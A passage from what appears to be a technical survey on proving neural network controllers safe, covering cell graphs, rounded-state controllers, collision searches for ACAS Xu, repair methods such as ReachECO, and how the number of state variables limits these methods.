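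A successful proof generally guarantees some margin for error, provided that touching a cell counts as reaching it. Vieira and colleagues build this into their definition, which requires the next states of each cell to lie in the interior of the union of its successors. The next states of a closed safe set of cells then lie strictly inside the set, and the system stays safe if they shift by less than their distance from the set's boundary. Rivas and colleagues use the same property to justify working with a learned model, since such a set remains closed if the model is slightly wrong.

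With half-open cells, a proof can succeed without a margin, but only if a cell boundary happens to fall in the right place. The earlier eight-cell grid proved the weaker controller safe from −2 up to but not including 2. The state −2 has no margin, but it lies on a cell boundary of that grid and belongs to the cell on the safe side. On a grid with no boundary at −2, the cell that contains −2 also contains states slightly further out. Those states escape, so the proof fails however small the cells are.

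The same limit applies to proofs that a system leaves a region. A state is *chain-recurrent* if the system can return to it when arbitrarily small shifts are allowed along the way. Vieira and colleagues note that every such state lies in a recurrent component of the graph. If the region contains a chain-recurrent state, refinement can shrink that state's component but cannot remove it.

The programs that make safety undecidable have no margin. Koiran, in *On the relations between dynamical systems and boolean circuits*, assumes that these systems compute with infinite precision. In the encoding above, the hundredth symbol on the tape changes x by only 2/4¹⁰⁰, so a tiny shift in x can alter that symbol. Slides for a 2023 talk, *Continuous robust simulation of Turing machines on low-dimensional dynamical systems*, list 1998 results by Maass and Orponen against simulating Turing machines in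 a bounded region when there are errors.

We can always get an answer if we allow for small errors. We choose an ε, such as the accuracy to which we trust the plant model, and make the cells small enough that (L + 1)w + η ≤ ε. If the search finds no path, the system is safe. If it finds one, that path gives an ε-chain by the argument above, so errors no larger than ε could lead the system into danger or off the grid. The real system may still be safe then, but only by a margin smaller than the accuracy of the model.

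## Controllers that are constant on each cell

Much of the work in building a cell graph is bounding the network's outputs on each cell. If we can change the controller, we can avoid this work by making it give the same output everywhere in a cell. We then run the network once per cell, and U_c contains a single control input.

### Rounding the state

The simplest way to make a controller constant on each cell is *state quantisation*, which rounds the state before the network receives it. Let q(x) be the centre of the cell that contains x. The controller then computes u = N(q(x)), where N is the network. We only have to run the network, so it can have any size and any type of layer.

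*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposed a rounding layer of this kind for networks outside a feedback loop. The layer is placed before an already trained network, and the number of possible rounded inputs limits how much computation verification takes. The term "quantised network" usually refers to a network that computes with low-precision numbers, rather than one with rounded inputs. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that low-precision arithmetic makes verification harder in theory for properties stated in terms of bits.

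Rounding the state removes the error from loose controller bounds. It also removes the error from bounding the controller and the plant separately, because the controller's output no longer varies with the state inside a cell. Differences between exact and computer arithmetic in the network also stop mattering, as long as we compute its outputs with the same code and on the same kind of chip as the finished system will use.

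The other errors remain. We still have to bound the plant's next states, and a box around them may include many states that the plant can't reach in one step. The graph still rounds these sets out to whole cells and joins single steps into paths that no trajectory follows. Sensor error still matters, because a state near the edge of a cell may produce a reading in a neighboring cell. We have to include the controller's outputs for all the cells that the reading could fall in.

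For example, suppose the plant is x′ = 1.5x + u, the controller is u = −x, and the safe set from −4 to 4 is split into two cells of width 4. The rounded controller outputs −2 on [0, 4] and 2 on [−4, 0). The first cell's next states run from −2 to 4, and the second's from −4 up to but not including 2. Neither cell has an edge to the outside node, so two cells are enough to prove the loop with the rounded controller safe. We needed four cells when we bounded the original controller and the plant separately.

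But this proof applies to the rounded loop, which behaves differently from the original. In the original loop, the state halves in every period and approaches zero. In the rounded loop, it moves from 1 to −0.5, then to 1.25, −0.125 and 1.8125, and keeps jumping within the range from −2 to 2.

More generally, for the plant x′ = ax + u and the controller u = −kx, with a and k positive, rounding changes the length of the true image of a cell of width w from |a − k|w to aw. The controller can no longer correct differences within a cell, so an unstable plant stretches every cell. Smaller cells shrink the jumps but do not remove them.

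### Searching backwards from collisions

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) used state quantisation to analyse these networks over their whole operating range. The analysis allowed any speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft itself and any speed up to 1,200 for the intruder.

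The other assumptions favour the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. An encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. It counts as a collision if they are within 500 feet horizontally when τ is zero.

Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings, and calculate the networks' inputs from the rounded values. Flying at one turn rate for a second changes the positions and velocities by an invertible linear map. This map takes a polyhedron to another polyhedron without any error, and it can also run backwards. The search for collisions works as follows:

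1. Take a set S of collision states and an advisory a that the aircraft was following just before. Compute the exact set P of states one second earlier.
2. Find all the cells that P overlaps. Run the network on the rounded state of each cell, once for every advisory that could have come before a.
3. Keep the parts of P that lie in cells where the network outputs a. If it outputs a in all of them, keep P whole.
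4. If one of these cells lies entirely outside the system's range, the rounded system has a path from an initial state to a collision. Otherwise, repeat the procedure from each part that is left.

If no parts are left for any starting set, the rounded system is safe for unlimited time, because any collision would happen after finitely many steps.

The cells here only determine the network's output. The search keeps the exact shape of each set instead of rounding it out to whole cells as a cell graph does, so it does not join steps into impossible paths. However, it has no fixed point at which to stop and must continue until every backward path has died out. Bak and Tran note that a path could in theory go on forever without reaching an initial state, but they never saw this happen. They check for collisions only once a second, so the analysis could miss one between checks.

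### Collisions in ACAS Xu

For the first attempt, the rounding steps were 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This gives 4 squares for the aircraft's position, 11 intervals for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for the heading. With five advisories and two cases for τ, which either stays at zero or counts down, there are

4 · 11 · 12 · 240 · 5 · 2 = 1,267,200 starting sets.

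The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then ran the original networks from the same initial states without rounding, and these runs also ended in collisions.

In one case, the aircraft is slow, and although the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, the turn is too late. In another, the intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system turns the aircraft back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. A third collision follows a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The switch occurs as the angle to the intruder passes −180 degrees and the network's input jumps to 180, which Bak and Tran suspect is the cause.

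Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations in which τ counts down and found seven collisions, none involving an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. The backward search found a collision involving an aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe with rounding steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision when the original networks controlled the aircraft.

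### The comparison with HorizontalCAS

Bak and Tran also repeated their analysis with the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for HorizontalCAS. This took 60.6 seconds, whereas the HorizontalCAS graph had taken 227 processor hours.

The 60.6 seconds are elapsed time on a server with 128 virtual processors, or up to 2.2 processor hours. That is still only about a hundredth of the 227 hours, but the two results also differ. The 227 hours were spent bounding the original HorizontalCAS networks on every cell, and those bounds hold for any turn rates. Bak and Tran ran rounded networks, and only in states from which a collision might follow.

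Other differences make the faster result more impressive, since the ACAS Xu networks have twice as many neurons per layer and cover a larger range of distances. The comparison shows that rounding can save a lot of work, but not how much faster one method would be than the other at proving the same statement.

### What a proof for the rounded system covers

If the search finds a collision that does not occur with the original networks, Bak and Tran halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove completeness, meaning that repeating this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

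The proof starts from the assumption that the original system is *robustly unsafe*, meaning that all initial states in some small ball receive the same sequence of advisories and end in a collision. Each advisory acts as an invertible linear map, so the whole sequence does too, and it maps the ball to an ellipsoid of collision states with positive volume. As the rounding steps shrink, one of the starting sets eventually fits inside this ellipsoid. Tracing that set backwards leads into the ball, where every state is the start of a real collision.

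If the collisions do not fill a ball, the argument relies on finite precision, because the halving must end once the rounding is as fine as the networks' 32-bit numbers. Bak and Tran acknowledge that this case is less practical.

Neither outcome of the theorem proves the original system safe, as they also point out. The procedure can stop too early. Suppose the plant is again x′ = 1.5x + u, with four cells of width 2, and the network computes u = −x except between 1.4 and 1.6, where a training error produces a narrow spike that reaches 2 at x = 1.5. The rounded controller runs the network only at −3, −1, 1 and 3, where it is correct. The next states range from −1 to 2 for the cell [0, 2) and from 0 to 3 for [2, 4], and the two negative cells are symmetrical. This proves the rounded system safe, so the procedure stops. But the original system moves from 1.5 to 4.25 and leaves the safe set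 in one step. Cells of width 1 would have made the procedure run the network at 1.5, but it stops before trying them.

To extend the proof to the original controller, we need to bound the difference between its output and the rounded output. If the difference on a cell is at most e, we can treat it as a disturbance and widen the range of next states by e on both sides. For u = −x without the spike, e is 1 on cells of width 2. The next states of [2, 4] then run from −1 to 4, the same range we got earlier by bounding the controller and the plant separately. Rounding has gained nothing, because a proof for the original network still needs a bound on that network. For a network that chooses from a list of actions, the difference may be as large as that between a left turn and a right turn.

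The alternative is to use the rounding layer in the finished system as well, so that the proof applies to the controller that runs. Bak and Tran suggest that this could help with certification, since the controller then behaves like a large lookup table. It still needs only as much storage as the network. However, rounding usually makes the controller perform slightly worse.

### Training on cells

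If the controller will receive rounded states in operation, we can train it on rounded states so that it learns to work with them. In Trainify, Jin and colleagues give the network the cell's lower and upper bounds in each state variable instead of the state itself. The network therefore has 2n inputs for a plant with n state variables, and it gives the same output for every state in a cell. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms need little change to train it.

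After each round of training, Trainify builds a cell graph with one control input per cell. For example, one mountain-car cell covers positions p from 0 to 0.2 and speeds v from 0 to 0.02, and the network outputs 0.001 there. The next position, p + v, is between 0 and 0.22, and the next speed, v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p), is between −0.0015 and about 0.0189. The paper gives −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the speed, apparently because it subtracts the output instead of adding it. A mistake like this in the software would leave real transitions out of the graph. Trainify finds the ranges of next states with a general numerical optimiser, which is not guaranteed to find the true extremes.

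Trainify then checks the required properties on the graph. If one fails, it splits the cells where the failure occurs, but only along the variables that appear in the property, and trains the network again. It does not check whether the counterexample found on the graph can occur in the actual system. A spurious counterexample therefore causes an extra round of training, though the finer cells may also improve the controller.

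Jin and colleagues tested ten networks on six control problems with up to four state variables and verified all 16 combinations of network and property. For networks with ordinary training, the reachability tool Verisig 2.0 verified 8 of the 16, could not decide 2, and did not support the other 6. Both kinds of network achieved about the same rewards. Some of the 16 proofs do not cover unlimited time, because the safety properties for two of the problems apply only to a fixed number of steps.

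*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* keeps the cells fixed and puts the rounding into a layer of the network that training does not change. Its tool, BBReach, starts from a box of initial states instead of building a graph of all the cells. It cuts the box along the cell boundaries, runs the network once for each piece, and computes the next states with a rigorous reachability tool. The number of boxes would otherwise grow rapidly, so BBReach merges neighbouring boxes into larger ones, which adds a little over-approximation.

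BBReach verified all 28 of its test cases, which had two to six state variables. The reachability tool Polar verified 24, and Verisig 2.0, which does not support ReLU networks, verified 11. Network size barely affected BBReach's running time. In a cruise-control problem, it took 15.4 seconds on one processor core for a network with three layers of 20 neurons and 15.2 seconds for one with four layers of 100. Verisig 2.0 took 113 and 2,617 seconds for the same two sizes. However, the other tools analysed networks without the rounding layer, so part of the advantage comes from giving BBReach an easier controller. The properties also cover only a limited time, in which the system must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region.

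*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work has extended these methods. A 2023 method gives each cell a linear function instead of a constant, which allows larger cells. In the example with u = −x, such a controller could output −x exactly and would not stretch the cells. A 2025 method covers controllers that choose their actions at random.

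### Controllers made of lookup tables

*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) presents a network that is constant on each cell. The network compares each input variable with a list of thresholds, usually 63, and records one bit for each comparison. Two states between the same thresholds therefore produce the same bits and the same output. Two layers of small lookup tables process the bits, and each table reads six bits and outputs one. For each control input, the controller counts the ones in a group of final bits and looks up the corresponding value.

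Although the finished controller contains only tables and counters, it can be trained by gradient descent. On four of five simulated robot tasks, it performed about as well as an ordinary network. On the fifth, making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run fast, its median score was 7,500, against the ordinary network's 11,500. A much larger version, with 255 thresholds, scored more than 10,300. Training takes a lot of computation, but on a small programmable chip the finished controller makes each decision in two or three clock cycles, using about two billionths of a joule.

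Such a controller is easy to change in a single cell, because a small additional circuit can detect that cell and correct the output there without affecting the others. Retraining, by contrast, can change the controller anywhere and may introduce new failures.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

ReachECO, the repair method that Kresse and colleagues introduced, uses a failed reachability analysis to decide which cells to change. The cell where the failure appears is often the wrong one to change, because the failure may already be unavoidable there. For example, a car may already be going too fast to stop before an obstacle.

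For example, suppose the plant is x′ = 1.5x + u, with control inputs limited to between −1 and 1, a safe set from −4 to 4, and cells of width 1. The controller wrongly outputs 0 on the cell [1, 2) and outputs −1 everywhere above 2. A system that starts at 1.5 moves to 2.25, 2.38, 2.56, 2.84, 3.27 and 3.90, and leaves the safe set in the seventh period. From the second period on, the controller already applies the strongest correction allowed, so only a change to the output on [1, 2) can prevent the failure. With an output of −1, the next states of this cell lie between 0.5 and 2, and the system stays safe.

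ReachECO finds such changes by combining a forward analysis with a backward search:

1. Compute the reachable boxes one control period at a time, as BBReach does, including the motion between decisions.
2. If a box can reach an unsafe state, try other control inputs from a finite list. If none of them works, go back one period and look for a sequence of inputs that stays safe for one period longer. Continue until a safe sequence exists or the search has reached the initial states.
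3. Combine the requirements from all the failures. Two failures may need different outputs in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one output per cell that satisfies every requirement and stays close to the original controller.
4. Change the controller and resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

The analysis stops when the boxes for one step lie inside those for the previous step. This is a fixed point, so it proves safety for unlimited time. ReachECO also records regions from which every available control input leads to failure, and treats them as unsafe from then on.

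Kresse and colleagues tested the method on three problems:

| Problem | State variables | Controllers | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | 5 | 153 on average | 19 s on average | Unlimited time |
| Car2D | 4 | 1 | 39 | 42 s | Until the car reaches its goal |
| Docking | 4 | 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 min | Until the spacecraft docks |

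In the cruise-control problem, the state is the gap to the car in front and the relative speed, which avoids the difficulty that Bacci and colleagues had with absolute positions. Before the repair, between 12 and 33 per cent of the simulated runs ended in a collision, depending on the controller. Afterwards, all five controllers reached a fixed point, so they are safe for unlimited time. The proofs cover about 96 per cent of the starting states in which the cars are getting closer, the gap is at most 100 metres and braking can still prevent a collision. The test problem is unrealistic, however, because it allows accelerations of 100 metres per second squared, about ten times that of gravity.

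ReachECO is much faster when it is given the already lost states in advance. For gaps of up to 30 metres, it took an average of 163 seconds without this information, 29 seconds when it identified the lost regions as it ran, and 3 seconds when it had the exact boundary from the start. With the exact boundary and gaps of up to 100 metres, it changed the controller's output in 8 per cent of states. Retraining with the same information also led to a proof, but changed the output in 97 per cent of states.

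In Car2D, a car must avoid two obstacles on the way to its goal. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the forward analysis found a possible failure after three periods. ReachECO changed 39 of 40,000 cells, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs rarely visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues do not determine whether the original controller had rare failures there that the simulations missed, or whether the over-approximation included states that the car cannot reach.

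In the docking problem, a spacecraft must slow down as it approaches its target. The proof covers more than 850 one-second periods. Its initial region is larger than the one in a 2025 verification competition, which no entry could verify in full. Before any changes, one controller broke the speed limit in 24 per cent of simulated runs from the initial region. It needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total, while another controller needed none. The analysis treats a spacecraft as docked once it is within 0.35 metres of the target in both directions and below the speed limit, so the proof does not cover what the controller would do if it kept running after that.

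### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems. The soundness theorem is that if ReachECO returns a controller with a proof for T steps or for unlimited time, no trajectory from the initial set enters the unsafe set during that time. This holds because ReachECO recomputes every step that a repair could have affected, so the final analysis applies to the final controller.

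By the termination theorem, ReachECO always stops, either with a proof or with the answer "unknown". There are finitely many controllers because there are finitely many cells and outputs. Each repair adds a requirement that rules out the controller that just failed. ReachECO never drops requirements that go back to the initial states, and it drops others only to make room for a new one of that kind, so it cannot loop forever.

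According to the completeness theorem, ReachECO finds a suitable repair whenever one exists, provided that the search tries every output and the constraint solver does not run out of time. A suitable repair must use the same cells and the same list of outputs, and must pass the same over-approximated safety test for T steps. If a safe controller exists but the bounds on the plant are too loose to prove it safe, ReachECO may still answer "unknown".

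Trying every output is rarely practical. In the main cruise-control experiment, ReachECO considered only full braking as a repair, and for docking it took its repairs from a simple backup controller. The theorem then applies only if the restricted search includes the outputs of some controller that passes the test.

Kresse and colleagues also list several practical limits. Searching many periods ahead takes a lot of computation unless some of the lost states are known in advance. A very unsafe controller may need many corrections, and the circuit for the worst docking controller nearly doubled in size. The bounds on the plant's motion are fairly coarse, and each new problem needs its own. They consider handling more state variables the most important remaining challenge, for both the proof and the repair.

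## How the number of state variables limits the method

A grid with κ intervals for each of n state variables has κⁿ cells. Each additional variable therefore multiplies the number of cells by κ, and halving the cell width multiplies it by 2ⁿ. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which current algorithms produce either small abstractions slowly or large, computationally demanding ones more quickly.

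### The growth in numbers

A search must store at least one bit per cell to record whether it has reached that cell. The table shows how quickly even this minimum grows.

| State variables | Cells, 8 intervals each | Cells, 80 intervals each | One bit per cell, 80 intervals | Cells that a cell-sized box can overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 6,400 | 800 bytes | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 512,000 | 64 kB | 8 |
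| 4 | 4,096 | 41 million | 5 MB | 16 |
| 6 | 262,144 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 33 GB | 64 |
| 12 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 6.9 × 10²² | 8.6 × 10²¹ bytes | 4,096 |

The last column concerns the edges. A box of next states that is no wider than a cell can still cross a cell boundary in every variable, in which case it overlaps two intervals per variable and therefore 2ⁿ cells. A box slightly wider than a cell can overlap three intervals per variable and therefore 3ⁿ cells, which is 729 cells for six variables.

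A coarse grid has fewer cells, but with many variables most of them lie on the grid's boundary. With κ intervals per variable, only (κ − 2)ⁿ of the κⁿ cells have no side on the boundary. When κ = 8, 44 per cent of the cells touch the boundary in two variables, 82 per cent in six and 97 per cent in twelve. Any excess in the bounds on these cells can add an edge to the outside node.

The number of cells that is certain to be enough for refinement to succeed also grows with the number of state variables. In the one-dimensional example with a safety margin of 0.25, it was 80 cells of width 0.1. The condition that gives this number limits the largest distance between two states in a cell, which is s√n for an n-dimensional cube with sides of length s. With six variables and the same margin, Lipschitz constant and ranges, the sides must therefore be shorter by a factor of √6. That gives (80√6)⁶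 ≈ 5.7 × 10¹³ cells, 216 times as many as in the table.

### Four separate costs

Suppose we want to analyse six variables with 80 intervals each. The growth affects the stages of the method differently.

Bounding the controller's output is the easiest step to spread over many computers because the cells are independent. In the mountain-car study, ReluVal needed about 0.2 milliseconds per cell. At that rate, 2.6 × 10¹¹ cells would take about 650 days on one processor, but 1,000 processors could finish in 16 hours.

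The edges take up the most space. If every cell has 64 successors, the graph has 1.7 × 10¹³ edges. Each cell's number fits in five bytes, so a full list of edges needs 84 terabytes. Storing only the first and last interval of each block of successors takes twelve bytes per cell, or about 3 terabytes. Recomputing the successors during the search takes no permanent storage.

The search itself needs random-access memory. Storing one bit per cell for the reached set and another for the queue takes 66 GB, which fits in a large server. The running time is proportional to the number of edges, so a computer that examines a billion edges per second would need just under five hours if it doesn't have to recompute the successors.

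With a lot of hardware, the method can therefore just about handle six variables. For twelve variables with 80 intervals each, bounding the network's outputs alone would take more than 400 billion years on one processor.

### What counts as a state variable

According to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the score tables that the networks replace also grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A network needs little storage on the aircraft, but proving it safe with a cell graph again requires dividing the state space into a grid.

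Both proofs in that study leave out variables to keep the grid small. The VerticalCAS table includes the intruder's vertical speed, but the verified networks do not take it as an input. Dividing it into 43 intervals, the number used for the aircraft's own climb rate, would increase the grid from 653,600 cells to 28 million and the network query time from 5.5 processor hours to about 240. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds. Dividing each speed into ten intervals would increase the grid from 74.1 million cells to 7.4 billion and the query time from 227 processor hours to about two and a half processor years.

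Controller memory multiplies the number of nodes in the same way. With the 9³ = 729 advisory sequences needed to model a pilot's delayed response, the VerticalCAS graph can have up to 476 million nodes. But the number of network queries stays the same, because each network depends only on the most recent advisory.

The size of the controller's input does not matter if a few state variables determine that input. The taxiing controller reads 128 pixels, and dividing the brightness of each pixel into just two intervals would give 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ cells. With the generator network, only the two state variables have to be divided.

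The number of control inputs matters only if we are designing a controller instead of checking one. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a designer must also divide the space of control inputs into cells, whose number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Checking a finished network doesn't require this division because the network already determines the control input for each state.

### The sizes of published proofs

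The table lists the largest analyses from the earlier sections, with their sizes and computing times.

| System | State variables | Cells | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 341,523 | 73 s | The car reaches the top of the hill |
| Runway taxiing | 2 | 16,384 | 51 h | The aircraft settles near the centreline and stays there |
| Emergency braking | 2 | 10,000 | 374 h | No collision from 5,739 of the cells |
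| VerticalCAS | 3 | 653,600 | 5.5 h | No near mid-air collision with a level intruder, for unlimited time |
| HorizontalCAS | 3 and a countdown | 74.1 million | 227 h | No near mid-air collision at fixed speeds, for unlimited time |
| Car2D | 4 | 40,000 | 42 s | No collision before the car reaches its goal |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Over 330 million | 15–65 min | The spacecraft keeps to the speed limit until it docks |
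| ACAS Xu | 5 and a countdown | 3.7 million starting sets | 32 min | No collision for fast aircraft with a rounded controller |

The times are not directly comparable. Those for the mountain car and the two CAS systems are processor times and cover only the computation of bounds on the networks. Bak and Tran's 32 minutes for ACAS Xu is elapsed time on a server with many processors. Kresse and colleagues ran the reachability analysis for Car2D and docking on a graphics processor. The number of docking cells follows from their statement that 3,309 cells are less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

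Among these studies, the proofs that use a full cell graph have at most three gridded variables. The four-variable proofs start from a limited initial region and end when the system reaches its goal. The ACAS Xu analysis has more variables, but it rounds the controller's input and does not build the graph.

Computing time also depends on how long each cell takes to analyze. Each taxiing cell took about 11 seconds, roughly 50,000 times as long as a mountain-car cell, because the method followed every pattern of on and off neurons through the image generator and the controller. Adding two variables with 220 intervals each to the mountain-car grid would have increased its total computing time by about the same factor.

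### Current benchmarks

Tools that compute reachable sets without a grid can handle more variables over a limited time. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition in which five such tools analysed 12 neural feedback loops. One loop has two state variables, one has three, six have four, two have six, and the two largest, an airplane and a quadrotor, have twelve.

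None of the 12 problems requires a proof over unlimited time. The shortest requirement covers 0.4 seconds of a double pendulum's motion, and the longest covers 40 seconds of a spacecraft's approach. The 2026 competition compared four tools, again on 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

In 2025, the tool CORA verified the quadrotor in 30 seconds. A grid with only eight intervals for each of the quadrotor's twelve variables would have 69 billion cells. CORA doesn't need a grid because it follows a single set of states through 50 control periods. At the start, six of the variables vary by up to 0.4 in either direction and the other six are zero. The proof doesn't cover other starting states or anything after five seconds.

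Some initial sets are much smaller. In the problem of controlling a rigid body's orientation, each of the six variables starts in an interval of width 0.01. Covering the range from −1 to 1 in every variable with boxes of this size would take 200⁶ = 6.4 × 10¹³ boxes.

Over-approximation can become a problem even when the initial set is small. For the inverted pendulum on a cart, CORA succeeded only after Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reduced the initial ranges to 40 per cent of their original size. For spacecraft docking, CORA's reachable set grew so much over time that the result was inconclusive, although the simulated runs looked stable. CORA had to split the set repeatedly to verify an ordinary navigation controller, which took 423 seconds, but it verified a controller trained on sets of states instead of single states in 2 seconds.

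### Using fewer cells

We need fewer cells if we make them small only where the proof requires it. VerticalCAS has narrow altitude intervals around zero, but because its cells form a regular grid, these intervals are just as narrow for every climb rate and every value of τ. Splitting individual cells, as in the mountain-car study, avoids this. If the proof needs small cells only along a surface, such as the boundary between safe and unsafe starting states, their number grows roughly as κⁿ⁻¹ instead of κⁿ. With 80 intervals for each of six variables, that is about 3.3 billion instead of 260 billion, but the count still grows exponentially with the number of variables. After splitting, we can no longer find successors by simple arithmetic, because the cell boundaries don't line up.

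A forward search can compute bounds only for the cells it reaches, when it first reaches each one. If the system stays within a tenth of the range of each of six variables, the search visits about a millionth of the grid, or 262,144 cells out of 2.6 × 10¹¹. However, the search does not show whether other starting states are safe, and the saving disappears if the initial set is large.

Kresse and colleagues' reachability-based repairs to the docking controllers added at most about 6,400 lookup tables to each controller's circuit. A simpler repair, which corrects every cell from which the controller could leave the safe region even if the spacecraft can't reach that cell, would have added at least 87,000.

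Bak and Tran's search works backwards from collisions, where the aircraft must be close together. With position steps of 500 feet, it needs only four squares for the aircraft's position, whereas a square grid over the system's whole range would need about 59,000. Speeds and headings still multiply the number of starting sets, because a collision can happen at any of them. The method also requires a plant that we can run backwards accurately, and the search may not end.

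Symmetry can reduce the number of state variables. Two aircraft in a horizontal plane have six variables, a position along two axes and a heading for each. HorizontalCAS needs only three, for relative position and heading, because moving or rotating both aircraft together does not change the problem. At the same resolution, a grid over all six variables would have (74.1 million)² ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁵ cells. This reduction is exact, but it fails when something fixed to the ground matters, such as a mountain or a restricted area.

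If left and right are also interchangeable, we need only half of the remaining cells. A trained network is rarely exactly symmetric, but we can make the controller symmetric by running the network only for intruders on the right. For an intruder on the left, we mirror the state, run the network, and mirror the resulting advisory. The proof then applies to this modified controller.

**Decomposition.** We can divide the variables into groups and build a separate graph for each group. With six variables and 80 intervals per variable, two groups of three need 2 · 80³ = 1,024,000 cells, while a single graph needs 2.6 × 10¹¹. Each group's graph treats the other group's variables as a disturbance within some assumed range. If each group stays in its range whenever the other group does, both stay in their ranges forever, by induction on the number of periods.

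This loses the relationship between the groups, which can make a proof impossible. Consider the loop

x′ = 0.5x + 0.6y

y′ = 0.5y − 0.6x.

Every period multiplies the distance from the origin by √(0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.78, so the system is safe, and a sufficiently fine grid over both variables proves it. If we instead treat the variables separately, with x between −a and a and y between −b and b, staying in these ranges requires 0.5a + 0.6b ≤ a and 0.5b + 0.6a ≤ b. Unless a and b are both zero, the first condition makes b smaller than a and the second makes a smaller than b, so no other ranges work. A neural controller often causes this problem because a single network usually reads all the variables, which connects every group of variables to every other.

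Binary decision diagrams, which store a set of cells as a compact graph of yes-or-no tests, work well for systems with few variables. According to Majumdar and colleagues, some recent tools have abandoned these diagrams because they slow down the computation. Their own method compresses the list of transitions into a neural network instead, and the memory it needed on their benchmarks did not grow with the number of state variables.

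The compression does not reduce the number of cells, and the method still has to compute every transition. It stores the full list on a hard drive and loads it in blocks to train the network. This works because training reads the data in a predictable order, whereas a graph search would read from scattered locations on the drive. The compression therefore reduces working memory, but it requires time for training and adds some spurious transitions.

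### A grid in a learned space

A robot with dozens of state variables may move in a way that a few numbers describe well. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a system of N variables. At each step, the first variable changes from x to arctan(4x) and the others halve. The others always go to zero, so the first alone determines which of two states the system settles in. A grid with five intervals for the first variable and three for each of the others has 5 · 3ᴺ⁻¹ cells, or about 1.5 × 10³² for N = 67, although five cells over the first variable alone would show the same two outcomes.

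MORALS tries to find such a description from recorded trajectories. It trains three networks together:

- An encoder h maps the robot's state x to a short list of numbers z, the latent state.
- A decoder reconstructs x from z.
- A third network g predicts the next latent state from the current one.

Training reduces the difference between a state and its reconstruction, and the difference between g(h(x)) and h(x′), where x′ is the robot's next state. If the recordings include both successes and failures, an optional loss term moves the final states of successes away from those of failures in the latent space. The networks keep every latent variable between −1 and 1, so the grid has a fixed range. MORALS keeps only the latent cells that contain an encoded sample state or are next to a cell that does, and then builds a Morse graph from the predictions of g.

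Vieira and colleagues applied this to a simulated humanoid robot with 67 state variables and a three-fingered manipulator with 96. The humanoid's latent space had only two dimensions. Its Morse graph had one region where the robot ends up in the desired position and another where it doesn't, with a set of undecided starting states between them.

These results are estimates because the training error is an average over recorded states and does not bound the error elsewhere. The graph may therefore lack edges for transitions that the robot makes. Two different states can also share a latent state but have different successors, while g predicts only one.

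To turn the graph into a safety proof, we would need a bound δ on the distance between g(h(x)) and h(x′) that holds for every state x the robot can be in. We could then widen every set of next latent states by δ. We would also have to mark a latent cell as unsafe if the encoder maps even one unsafe state into it. Both steps require a model of the robot and a proof over all 67 variables. This avoids the large grid but leaves a very difficult neural network verification problem.

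### Proofs without a grid

Several methods prove safety for unlimited time without dividing the whole state space into cells. Each needs something else instead, often from an expert.

Bacci and colleagues' method requires a template, a list of directions for the faces of its polyhedra. Boxes and octagons were enough for a bouncing ball, but the two harder problems needed templates made by hand. The largest problem, cruise control, has six state variables, and the method found invariants of about 610 polyhedra on average, in just under three minutes. This problem is easier than its six variables suggest, because the car in front has a constant speed and the controller reads only the gap and its own car's speed. Balancing a pole on a cart involves four variables, but the template covers only the pole's angle and its rate of change, so the proof shows that the pole stays up but doesn't cover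 how far the cart moves.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) starts from a candidate invariant. Its method bounds the network's output on the whole candidate set and uses a solver to check whether every next state is still in the set. If the result is inconclusive, the method cuts the set in half along every dimension and checks each piece. It doesn't build a graph of the pieces, because the next states from each piece can be anywhere in the candidate set.

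One test of this method used a robot in a two-dimensional maze. For a controller with two layers of 1,024 neurons and a random disturbance, the proof took 5.2 seconds and 409 calls to the network verifier. Each cut makes four pieces in two dimensions but would make 64 in six, so the exponential growth returns if the method has to cut often. If the candidate is not an invariant, the system may still be safe, but the user must propose another candidate.

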